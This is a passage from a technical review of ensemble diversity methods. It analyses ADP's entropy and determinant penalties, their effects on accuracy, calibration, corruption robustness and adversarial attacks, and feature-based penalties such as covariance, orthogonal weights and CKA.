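If one member moves a tiny amount of probability ε from a wrong class to the true one, its cross-entropy falls by ε/q. The ensemble's average prediction shifts by only ε/M, and its entropy falls by (ε/M) log[q(C − 1)/(1 − q)], where the fraction in brackets is the ratio of the true class's average probability to the wrong class's. At the optimum, the fall in cross-entropy equals α times the fall in entropy.

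The equation helps in choosing α. Pang and colleagues give the example of five members and 1,000 classes, where a target of q = 0.9 requires α ≈ 0.61. Solving it for other cases shows how much the meaning of α depends on the setting:

| Members | Classes | α needed for q = 0.9 | q when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

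Pang and colleagues used α = 2 with three members on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. By their equation, the ideal members would give the true class a probability of only 59% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100. The true class would still be clearly ahead, because the remaining probability is spread over many classes. Real networks may not reach these values, but the values imply that ADP with this setting trains members to be far less confident than ordinary training does. α needs to be chosen again when the number of classes or members changes.

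The effect is close to that of label smoothing, a standard technique for single networks. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others with a mix of that target and an even spread over all classes (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*). With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The entropy term also has a single-network counterpart. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) penalised low-entropy predictions and showed that this is closely related to label smoothing.

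But label smoothing fixes the target for every wrong class in every network, while ADP's entropy term constrains only the members' average prediction. Members can depart from an even spread in many ways that cancel out, and the determinant term selects among them. Both terms can reach their maximum together if the number of wrong classes is a multiple of the number of members. The wrong classes then split into equal groups, one per member, and each member divides its remaining probability evenly over its own group and gives zero to the other wrong classes. The last row of the earlier table shows this with two wrong classes per member.

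Any such division gives the same loss, and the division can differ from image to image. Pang and colleagues describe a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 on two different images of dogs. On the first it gives 0.1 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", and on the second it gives 0.1 each to "plane", "truck" and "cat". They call the method adaptive because of this flexibility, which avoids tying a member permanently to certain wrong classes.

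If the wrong classes cannot be divided evenly among the members, the two terms conflict. With five members and nine wrong classes, for example, one member could take a single class and the other four could take two each. If all members keep the same probability for the true class, the single class receives twice as much average probability as any other wrong class, which lowers the entropy. Pang and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 and still found that robustness improved, so an even split does not seem to matter much in practice.

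### Too few classes, or too many

The number of classes limits how many members the penalty can handle, which Pang and colleagues do not discuss. The remainders have $C-1$ entries, and no more than $C-1$ vectors of that length can be linearly independent. With more members than wrong classes, the determinant is always zero and its logarithm is undefined. On ten classes the limit is nine members, and even at nine, the ideal solution requires each member to put its entire remainder on one wrong class. Pang and colleagues timed ADP with 20 members on CIFAR-10. That run can still indicate how long the calculation takes, but the penalty as defined could not have made those 20 members diverse. Any finite value must have come from rounding or a safeguard in the code.

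ADP therefore does not work with two classes, as in a test for whether a scan shows a tumour. There is only one wrong class, so normalisation turns every remainder into the single number 1, and ADP treats all members as identical. With three classes, ADP can handle only two members. Negative correlation learning has no such restriction, because it also compares the probabilities of the true class.

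Large numbers of classes cause a different difficulty. In the ideal solution, each nonzero wrong entry is M(1 − q)/(C − 1). With three members and q = 0.9, this is 0.033 for ten classes but 0.0003 for 1,000. Pang and colleagues suspected that such small values could hinder training, and offered this as a reason why ADP improved robustness less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because small entries would not weaken the determinant term in exact arithmetic, where normalisation restores every remainder to length 1. The difficulty would have to come from limited numerical precision, a safeguard that is large compared with the entries, or some other part of training.

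They suggest reversing temperature scaling by training at a high temperature, which makes the wrong-class probabilities larger, and testing at a temperature of 1. They also suggest using more members, so that each has a smaller group of classes and therefore larger entries, or computing the entropy over a random subset of classes. They left all of these for future work.

ADP also deletes the entry of the true class, which is not always the largest. If a member misclassifies a training image, the wrong class it predicts stays in the comparison. The penalty then pushes apart the predictions of members that make the same mistake, as in the example of the dog, the cat and the truck. This rarely happens when a network fits almost all its training images.

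### Does ADP discard real similarity between classes?

A photograph of a dog usually looks more like a cat than a truck, and a good classifier's probabilities tend to reflect this. In ADP's ideal solution, however, only one member may give "cat" any probability on a given image, though which member does so can vary between images. The others must give "cat" zero probability, while at least one of them gives some probability to less similar classes. Averaging the members' predictions does not restore the similarity, because the average gives every wrong class the same probability. The ideal solution is the same for any positive β, however small.

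This is probably too pessimistic for real networks. The theory treats each image in isolation, but a network must also classify similar-looking images whose true label is "cat", and it cannot easily give "cat" a probability near zero on one image and a high one on another that looks almost the same. Some of the similarity should therefore survive training, especially with moderate penalty weights.

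In *DICE*, Rame and Cord similarly object that ADP makes members less accurate because it forces them to rank the wrong classes differently, and these rankings matter. As evidence, they cite *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) for the finding that non-maximal logits tend to be further apart on familiar kinds of images than on unfamiliar ones.

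That evidence does not establish the conclusion. Liang and colleagues studied how to detect unfamiliar images. Their method divides the logits by a large temperature, changes the input slightly to raise the network's confidence, and rejects images if the resulting confidence is low. In one test, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The method does not change how the network classifies familiar images.

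*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises the analysis behind the temperature step, which uses one measure of how far the largest logit stands out from the rest and another of how far the rest differ among themselves. Both depend on the spread of the logits and not on which class has which logit, so exchanging the logits of "cat" and "truck" would change neither. ADP's ideal members would also have widely spread logits, since they give some wrong classes a moderate probability and others almost none.

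Pang and colleagues also found a drop in members' accuracy, but its cause is unclear. In their CIFAR-10 test, more than half of the average increase in members' errors appeared with the entropy term alone, which suggests that lower confidence is part of the cause. The ranking explanation is still possible, because the entropy term alone also made the members' non-maximal predictions much more diverse.

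Research on label smoothing provides better evidence on whether losing information about class similarity is harmful. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing removes much of the information about how closely an image resembles the wrong classes. For example, the features of a network trained without smoothing showed gradual differences in how much a picture of a poodle resembled a tench, a kind of fish, and these differences virtually disappeared with smoothing. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

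The loss did matter for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of a "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is one-sided to call the two methods incompatible, but identifies circumstances in which smoothing does become ineffective.

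These results suggest that an ADP ensemble can lose information about class similarity without becoming less accurate, but that it may be a poor teacher, since its ideal average prediction gives all wrong classes the same probability. The comparison is only approximate, because label smoothing gives every network the same target, while ADP requires members to differ in which wrong classes they rate as more likely. These differences may have nothing to do with the image, and learning them could use capacity that a small network needs for classification.

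Mehrtens and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the determinant to other inputs. Their Sample Diversity regulariser generates one random-noise image for each real image in the batch and rewards members for producing logit vectors at right angles to each other on the noise images. The real images contribute only the ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss doesn't directly force members to rank the wrong classes of a dog photograph differently. Noise has no true class, so the method keeps all $C$ logits, which raises the maximum number of members from $C-1$ to $C$. Logits can also be negative, so two vectors can be at right angles without favouring separate sets of classes. The method relies instead on the assumption that making members disagree about noise will also make them differ usefully on real images.

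## What spreading the non-maximal predictions does to accuracy, confidence and robustness

In Pang and colleagues' tests, ADP made most members less accurate but the ensembles slightly more accurate. They trained three ResNet-20s (20-layer image networks) on each data set, with α = 2 and β = 0.5 for ADP. The table gives percentage error rates on 10,000 test images. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

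| Data set | Average member, independent | Average member, ADP | Ensemble, independent | Ensemble, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.50 | 9.53 | 6.78 | 6.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.73 | 39.63 | 30.35 | 29.80 |

Averaging helped the ADP members much more than independently trained ones. On CIFAR-100 it removed 9.8 points of error, compared with 5.4. But the individual ADP members had error 3.9 points higher, which offset most of the extra benefit. The net gains come to 4, 22 and 55 test images, and Pang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary over repeated runs.

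Rame and Cord repeated the comparison with larger networks and three runs per setting, using ADP as a baseline for *DICE*. Some of their ensembles consist of separate networks, and others consist of branches that share their early layers and split near the end. The table shows some of their accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Data set and network | Members | Independent | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
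| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 4 separate | 77.38 ± 0.12 | 77.51 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-2 | 3 separate | 80.01 ± 0.15 | 80.01 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 4 branches | 76.78 ± 0.19 | 77.21 ± 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-2 | 4 branches | 79.10 ± 0.08 | 79.71 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 4 branches | 94.75 ± 0.08 | 94.92 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 3 branches | 95.62 ± 0.06 | 95.43 ± 0.12 |

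ADP barely helped ensembles of separate networks. Its 0.13-point gain for four ResNet-32s is within the spread between runs, while adding a fifth independently trained network gained 0.44 points. Branched networks gained more from ADP on CIFAR-100, perhaps because members that share layers start out more alike, so a penalty has more similarity to reduce. Rame and Cord tuned their own method on held-out images but kept ADP's original loss weights in every setting, so ADP might do better if tuned.

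Mehrtens and colleagues tested the same ensemble as Pang and colleagues, five separate ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. Both teams measured 93.6% accuracy when the networks were trained independently. With ADP, Pang and colleagues measured 93.8%, and Mehrtens and colleagues, who used smaller penalty weights, measured 93.3%. On CIFAR-100, Mehrtens and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 72.6% to 71.9% with ADP. For separate networks, the effect on accuracy is too small and inconsistent to be a reason for using ADP.

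### Underconfident ensembles

The effect on confidence is much larger. With α = 2, the equation of Pang and colleagues gives an ideal probability for the true class of only 0.59 with three members and ten classes, and 0.45 with four members and 100 classes. Networks that learn to assign such low probabilities on training images will probably assign no higher ones on new images. If they classify about 77% of new images correctly, they are badly underconfident.

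*DICE* contains measurements for almost exactly this case, an ensemble of four ResNet-32 branches on CIFAR-100.

| Measure | Independent | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before temperature scaling | 7.5% | 21.1% |
| Fitted temperature | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after temperature scaling | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-entropy before temperature scaling | 0.855 | 1.085 |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.810 | 0.851 |

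A fitted temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one below 1 indicates underconfidence. ADP therefore turned mild overconfidence into strong underconfidence, as the equation predicts. Attributing this change to the entropy term is an inference, because Rame and Cord did not isolate that term. They attribute lower temperatures to disagreement between members, which probably contributes too.

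The measured gap is smaller than the equation implies. Training may not reach the ideal solution, and Rame and Cord average logits, which raises confidence when members assign higher probability to different wrong classes. If one member gives a wrong class a probability near zero, that class gets a very low score in the average, even if another member gives it a much higher probability.

ADP's probabilities are misleading without rescaling, but temperature scaling corrects most of the miscalibration. After scaling, a second calibration measure, which groups the predictions differently, shows almost no difference between the two ensembles. Cross-entropy remains higher with ADP, even though the ADP ensemble is more accurate.

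The entropy term may not be the whole explanation. Mehrtens and colleagues report using α = 0.125, and the equation gives almost full confidence at that value. Yet with five separate networks on CIFAR-100, ADP's calibration error was 12.8% even after temperature scaling, compared with 5.5% for independent training. Either their code weights the terms differently from the original loss, or the determinant term also harms calibration.

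They also tried 20 members on CIFAR-100, in an architecture with shared early layers. Pang and colleagues had suggested adding members to handle large numbers of classes. Going from five members to 20 raised calibration error from 10.6% to 18.9% with ADP, but only from 3.6% to 4.3% with independent training.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

ADP looks better when the test images differ from the training images. Mehrtens and colleagues compared it with negative correlation learning and with Sample Diversity, their own penalty, which makes members disagree about random noise instead of real images. They used test sets with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, at five strengths. The table shows accuracy and calibration error (both in per cent, averaged over three runs) for five separate ResNet-20s, on clean images and on the most strongly corrupted ones.

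| Data set and method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, independent | 93.6 | 54.3 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10, NCL | 93.4 | 53.8 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ADP | 93.3 | 54.9 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Sample Diversity | 93.3 | 57.9 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, independent | 72.6 | 30.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, NCL | 62.3 | 26.7 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
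| CIFAR-100, ADP | 71.9 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Sample Diversity | 70.8 | 30.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

ADP was the best calibrated method on heavily corrupted images and the worst on clean ones, so a user would have to know which kind to expect. The calibration figures are also optimistic, because Mehrtens and colleagues used labelled test images to fit a separate temperature to each corruption strength. In practice, people seldom have labels for the corrupted images their system will receive.

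The NCL results are weak evidence about the method itself, because the problem probably lies in this particular implementation. Training became unstable at any λ above 0.00001, and even at that value accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by ten points. Shui and colleagues had used λ = 0.1 on the same data set without losing accuracy.

Sample Diversity gave the largest improvement in the comparison, 3.6 points of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It also helped when members shared parameters, by 2.2 points with shared early layers and by 3.3 points in a design where members share nearly all their weights. With shared early layers, Mehrtens and colleagues tried several variants, which show where the benefit comes from:

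| Variant | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Independent training | 52.3% |
| Sample Diversity | 54.5% |
| With four times as many noise images | 56.2% |
| Combined with ADP | 56.0% |
| Only during the first three epochs | 51.6% |
| With real photographs instead of noise | 52.0% |

The penalty has to act throughout training, since a diverse start alone did not help. Its failure with real photographs is harder to explain. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that freshly generated noise works better than a limited pool of pictures. Alternatively, noise may work better because it resembles some of the test corruptions, in which case the penalty might help less against other changes, such as a new camera or a different hospital. Separate results for each corruption type would help decide between these explanations, but the published figures are averages over all the corruptions.

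Mehrtens and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles could recognise unfamiliar images by their low confidence. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image receives more confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance. For separate networks trained on CIFAR-100, independent training and ADP both scored 0.80, and Sample Diversity scored 0.92. When the networks shared early layers, ADP scored 0.70 and independent training scored 0.80. Mehrtens and colleagues explain that ADP also lowers confidence on familiar images, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

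They also removed ADP's limit on the number of ensemble members by replacing the determinant with an average distance between pairs of predictions. (The printed distance formula omits a square, so its terms cancel as written.) With 11 members on CIFAR-10, more than the original penalty allows, this version reached 55.2% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54.4% for independent training. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.4 points lower than with independent training.

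### Adversarial attacks

Pang and colleagues designed ADP to resist adversarial examples, and their original results were strong. They made adversarial examples against each ensemble member and tested them on the others. The other members misclassified these examples less often with ADP than with independent training.

In the main test, the attacker knew the ensemble's weights and attacked the whole ensemble with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image and repeatedly changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss, keeping each pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. Pang and colleagues used ten steps and a limit of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, independently trained ensembles classified 23.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 48.4% for ADP ensembles.

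Most of this gain did not depend on the determinant, since accuracy under attack was 43.2% with the entropy term alone. The gain was also much smaller with five members, from 37.4% to 44.2%, and at α = 2 the entropy term allows five members to be more confident than three (an ideal probability of 0.75 instead of 0.59). Both results suggest that much of the gain came from lower confidence rather than from disagreement over wrong classes.

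Lower confidence can make a network look more robust than it is. A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss, and training that changes this slope can slow the attack. Images that fool the network may still exist within the perturbation limit even when the attack doesn't find them. Researchers therefore try to design adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including ADP, and broke all of them, reducing accuracy substantially below the original claims. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary network. Nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak.

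In ADP's case, Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how the attack searched for adversarial examples. An attacker has to choose a suitable search method and give it enough steps and enough fresh starts. The PGD test on ADP began from a random start and took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could get no further than the middle. The same attack without the random start was stronger on CIFAR-10 at this limit, and reduced ADP's accuracy to 46.6%.

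Another attack might succeed where this one failed, so the accuracies of 48.4% for ADP and 23.4% for independent training are only upper limits against changes of that size. The difference between them does not measure how much protection ADP adds. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. At a limit of 0.02, adding ADP raised accuracy under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2%. This gain is smaller, but it improves on a defence that already works. It still needs a stronger test, since Tramèr and colleagues found that many other defences made adversarial training less effective when added to it.

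### Penalties on input gradients

Whether an attack transfers depends on how the members' predictions change when someone alters the image. Another group of penalties acts on this directly. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of member $j$'s loss with respect to the pixels, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A small step of length $s$ along member $i$'s gradient changes member $j$'s loss by about

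$$s\,\lVert g_j\rVert \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they are parallel, an attack on one member also works on the other. If they are at right angles, a small step against one has almost no effect on the other.

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed such a penalty in 2019. In Jung and Song's form, it adds to the loss the average cosine over all pairs of members and a term that rewards different predictions. Ross and colleagues (2020) also encourage members' gradients to be at right angles.

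This protection is also limited, because an attacker can target all members at once by following their average gradient. The average of three perpendicular gradients of equal length is 58% (1/√3) as long as each one, so the attack slows down but does not stop. The formula also holds only for small steps, and gradients can line up again as the image changes. Diverse gradients may also slightly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Rame and Cord's *DICE* cites a 2020 paper by Dabouei and colleagues that found this effect and attributed it to members relying on different sets of features.

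Jung and Song's 2025 defence trims one adversarially trained network in several ways and combines the resulting smaller networks into an ensemble. They compared four diversity losses in the final training stage using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning, with perturbations limited to about 0.03. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under attack was 46.9% with ADP's loss and 47.5% with Kariyappa and Qureshi's. The other two losses, which make members vulnerable to different attacks, reached 47.9% and 48.1%.

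ADP also came last under the three other attacks and with a second architecture, but the gradient penalty's lead over it was never more than 0.8 points. Jung and Song report each result as a single figure, with no spread, so the comparison only suggests a ranking. It also cannot show whether ADP adds any robustness to adversarial training, because it includes no version without a diversity loss.

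## Penalties computed directly on features

Penalties on outputs can do little to make ensemble members differ once every member fits the training data. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, encountered this problem with LITE, a small network that classifies sequences such as sensor readings. A single LITE network reached 100% training accuracy on most of their 128 data sets.

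Ensemble members can differ more in their features than in their outputs. The final layer might turn 64 features into ten logits, so very different feature vectors can produce the same answer. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord aim for members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". For example, one member might recognise a lorry by its wheels and another by its outline. If a wall hides the wheels in a new photograph, only the first should misclassify the lorry.

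A penalty on feature similarity is easy to satisfy without any benefit to the ensemble. Multiplying a member's features by an invertible matrix, and its final-layer weights by the inverse, changes the features but leaves every prediction the same. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on which of these transformations its similarity measure ignores.

### Distances between feature vectors

The simplest penalties take the feature vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that two members compute from the same input, and lower their cosine or raise their Euclidean distance:

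$$\cos(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert},\qquad \lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

Both measures match features by position, although the order of a network's features is arbitrary. Suppose one member computes (1, 0) for every cat and (0, 1) for every dog, and another computes (0, 1) for cats and (1, 0) for dogs. The cosine between their features is 0 on every image, even though the two members have the same features in a different order and make the same predictions if their final weights are reordered to match. Multiplying a member's features by ten and dividing its final weights by ten can also increase the Euclidean distance without changing the member's predictions.

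Rame and Cord report that pushing features apart reduced performance, whether they used absolute differences, Euclidean distance or the negative cosine. They attribute this to the measures' failure to account for symmetries such as the reordering of features. That is probably only part of the explanation, because reordering features does no harm by itself. The penalties must also have disturbed features that the members needed.

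Abdullayev and colleagues use cosines differently. Their loss is

$$L=\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\frac{F_i\cdot G_j}{\lVert F_i\rVert\,\lVert G_j\rVert}\right|$$

where $F_i$ and $G_j$ come from the final convolutional layer of the member in training and of an earlier member. The indices appear to number the features, in which case the loss compares features at different positions and can detect many reordered copies. However, the printed formula leaves out pairs with the same index. If a member's own features are already at right angles to one another, an exact copy of it would have a loss of zero.

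The members train one after another. The first uses cross-entropy alone, and each later one adds the average of $L$ over all earlier members, weighted equally with cross-entropy. Abdullayev and colleagues compared ensembles of two to five members, with five runs per configuration. Four decorrelated members had the highest mean accuracy, 84.96%. They were significantly better than four independent members but not significantly different from five independent ones, so the practical benefit is about one network saved out of five. The penalty made only a marginal difference with two members, and a fifth decorrelated member did not raise mean accuracy further.

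### Covariance between features

A covariance penalty compares every feature of one member with every feature of another over a batch of $n$ examples. Let the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the two members' features, with one row per example and the mean subtracted from each column. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}X^{\top}Y\right\rVert_F^2$$

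Reordering or rotating either member's features leaves this sum unchanged, so a reordered copy receives the same penalty as an exact one.

Penalising covariance between members' features resembles DeCov, a 2016 method that penalises covariance between the features inside a single network. *WLD-Reg* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network can lower the DeCov penalty by shrinking all its features and compensating with larger weights in the next layer. Ensemble members can do the same. If two members shrink their features to a tenth of their size and enlarge the next layer's weights to match, the penalty between them falls by a factor of 10,000 and no prediction changes. Two methods that learn image features without labels avoid this problem. Barlow Twins uses correlations, which do not depend on scale, and VICReg adds a term that keeps the variances from shrinking.

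Covariance detects only linear relationships. Suppose a feature of one member takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a feature of another member is its square, with values 1, 0 and 1. The covariance is zero, although the first feature determines the second.

Accurate members also cannot bring the penalty to zero. Each member computes its logit for "cat" as a weighted sum of its features, so if the cross-covariance matrix between two members' features were zero, their logits for "cat" would be uncorrelated. That is impossible if both logits rise whenever the image shows a cat. Too strong a penalty therefore interferes with classification. Penalties that take the true class into account are designed to avoid this conflict.

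### Orthogonal weights

Another approach compares the members' weights, which requires no data. One version, from Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, flattens the weights of each member's layer into a vector $w_i$ and penalises the average squared cosine over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

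Weights at right angles can still produce identical outputs. If two inputs to a layer are always equal, a member with weights (1, 0) and a member with weights (0, 1) give the same result. With two layers, this can happen even when the inputs are unrelated. One member's first layer might pass two inputs through unchanged, while another's swaps them. Flattened, these weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are at right angles, but the second member's next layer can swap the values back, so both members give the same output.

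When Abdullayev and colleagues made the ensemble members' convolutional filters orthogonal, the resulting features stayed similar, so they applied the penalty to the features instead.

### Comparing which examples look alike

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching individual features. It first measures, separately for each member, how similar that member's features are for every pair of examples. With plain inner products as the similarity, this gives the n × n tables $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then compares the two tables:

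$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $H$ removes the means. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that with inner products this equals the squared cross-covariance, apart from dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. A linear HSIC penalty is therefore a covariance penalty in another form. CKA also divides by each member's HSIC with itself, which removes the overall scale:

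$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Of the formula's three norms, only the one in the numerator is squared. Some later papers print the formula differently. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), for example, squares all three, so identical features would not generally score 1.

The table applies three measures to four examples, for which the first member computes the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In every row, the second member's final layer can undo the change to these features, so the two members can make identical predictions.

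| Second member's features | Average cosine | Squared cross-covariance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two features swapped | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both features divided by 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| First feature multiplied by 10 | 0.77 | 101 | 0.71 |

CKA handles reordering and overall scaling correctly, but not the unequal scaling in the last row. This error grows with the number of features. With 64 uncorrelated features of equal variance, multiplying one of them by ten lowers CKA from 1 to 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicated and redundant features can also distort CKA.

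Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change to the features cannot distinguish between sets of features when there are at least as many linearly independent features as examples. Such a measure would be useless as a penalty on a batch of 128 images with 256 features per member.

Linear CKA also misses the squared feature described earlier, giving it a score of 0. Replacing the inner product with another similarity function, or kernel, can help. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 raises the score to 0.26. For a suitable class of kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent, though Kornblith and colleagues stress that it does not estimate mutual information, which measures dependence on a different scale.

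Computing the penalty on batches is also a problem, because the usual HSIC estimate can inflate similarity in small samples (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). For unrelated random features with equal variance, linear CKA is roughly $p/(n+p)$ with $p$ features and $n$ examples. With 128 examples, this is about 0.33 for 64 features and 0.80 for 512, although the true similarity is zero. An unbiased estimator of HSIC is safer when there are many features.

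Training can exploit these weaknesses. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and retrained it to keep its outputs while minimising the CKA between its layers. The pattern of similarities changed greatly, but accuracy fell only to 85.4%. They also proved that CKA can fall sharply when a group of examples moves far enough in one direction, even if the classes remain just as easy to separate. In one test, they shifted the features of one CIFAR-10 class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted features dropped to almost zero, yet a single linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both.

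These experiments compared layers of one network, or a set of features with an altered copy, rather than ensemble members. But members trained with a CKA penalty can also lower their score without learning different things, so a low score after training is weak evidence that they have.

### CKA as a training penalty

Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, added CKA to the training loss of ensembles. They first considered using the average CKA over all pairs of members, but found that this penalty pushes members apart most weakly when they are nearly identical and most need separating. CKA is the cosine of the angle φ between two members' centred tables of similarities, after each table is flattened into a vector and scaled to length 1. The slope of the cosine is −sin φ, which is close to zero when φ is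 small.

Their alternative treats the vectors as particles on a sphere that repel one another, and adds up an energy for each pair:

$$\varphi^{-s}=\big(\arccos \mathrm{CKA}\big)^{-s},\qquad s>0$$

At a CKA of 0.99 the angle is 0.14 radians, and the slope with respect to the angle has a magnitude of 0.14 for plain CKA and about 700 for the energy with $s=2$. At a CKA of 0.5 the magnitudes are 0.87 and 1.7. ADP's log-determinant has a similar advantage over a plain sum of cosines. The printed formula for the energy centres each table on one side only, which agrees with the definition by Kornblith and colleagues if the features already have zero mean, but not in general.

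Smerkous and colleagues applied the penalty to several layers at once. In a second version, they also applied it to synthetic outliers, such as grids, noise and badly distorted photographs, and trained the members to make uncertain predictions on these images. The table shows results for ensembles of five networks. The last row for each data set gives the area under the ROC curve for recognising unfamiliar images. These were clothing for Dirty-MNIST (handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous), house numbers for CIFAR-10, and textures for TinyImageNet.

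| Data set and measure | Independent | Energy penalty | Penalty and synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST, accuracy | 83.92% | 83.68% | 84.09% |
| Dirty-MNIST, calibration error | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Dirty-MNIST, unfamiliar images | 0.861 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 96.34% | 96.23% | 96.24% |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
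| TinyImageNet, accuracy | 62.95% | 63.10% | 61.88% |
| TinyImageNet, calibration error | 8.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| TinyImageNet, unfamiliar images | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.909 |

The energy penalty alone hardly changed accuracy. It clearly improved the detection of unfamiliar images on Dirty-MNIST, but only slightly in the other two cases, where the results include no measure of spread over repeated runs. Most of the improvement in those two cases came when synthetic outliers were added to training. The independent ensembles were not trained on these outliers, so the gain may come more from training the ensemble to give uncertain predictions than from separate features.

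The energy version's predicted advantage over plain CKA also appeared only in some tests. Smerkous and colleagues compared the two within Stein variational gradient descent, a Bayesian method that trains several networks while pushing them apart. On TinyImageNet, the energy version had higher accuracy (61.4% against 60.2%) and lower calibration error (3.7% against 8.3%). But plain CKA was better at recognising CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, with an area under the curve of 0.795 against 0.729.

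The earlier paper *Reducing Overestimation Bias by Increasing Representation Dissimilarity in Ensemble Based Deep Q-Learning* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) used CKA only to measure similarity. In Q-learning, a network estimates the future reward of each available action and an agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Ensembles reduce this bias by averaging their members' estimates or taking the lowest, but this achieves little if the members are alike. Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks on a simple game called Catcher and looked at four moments in the run. The agent scored better at the two moments when CKA was low than at the two when it was high, but four moments from one run cannot show that similarity caused the poor scores.

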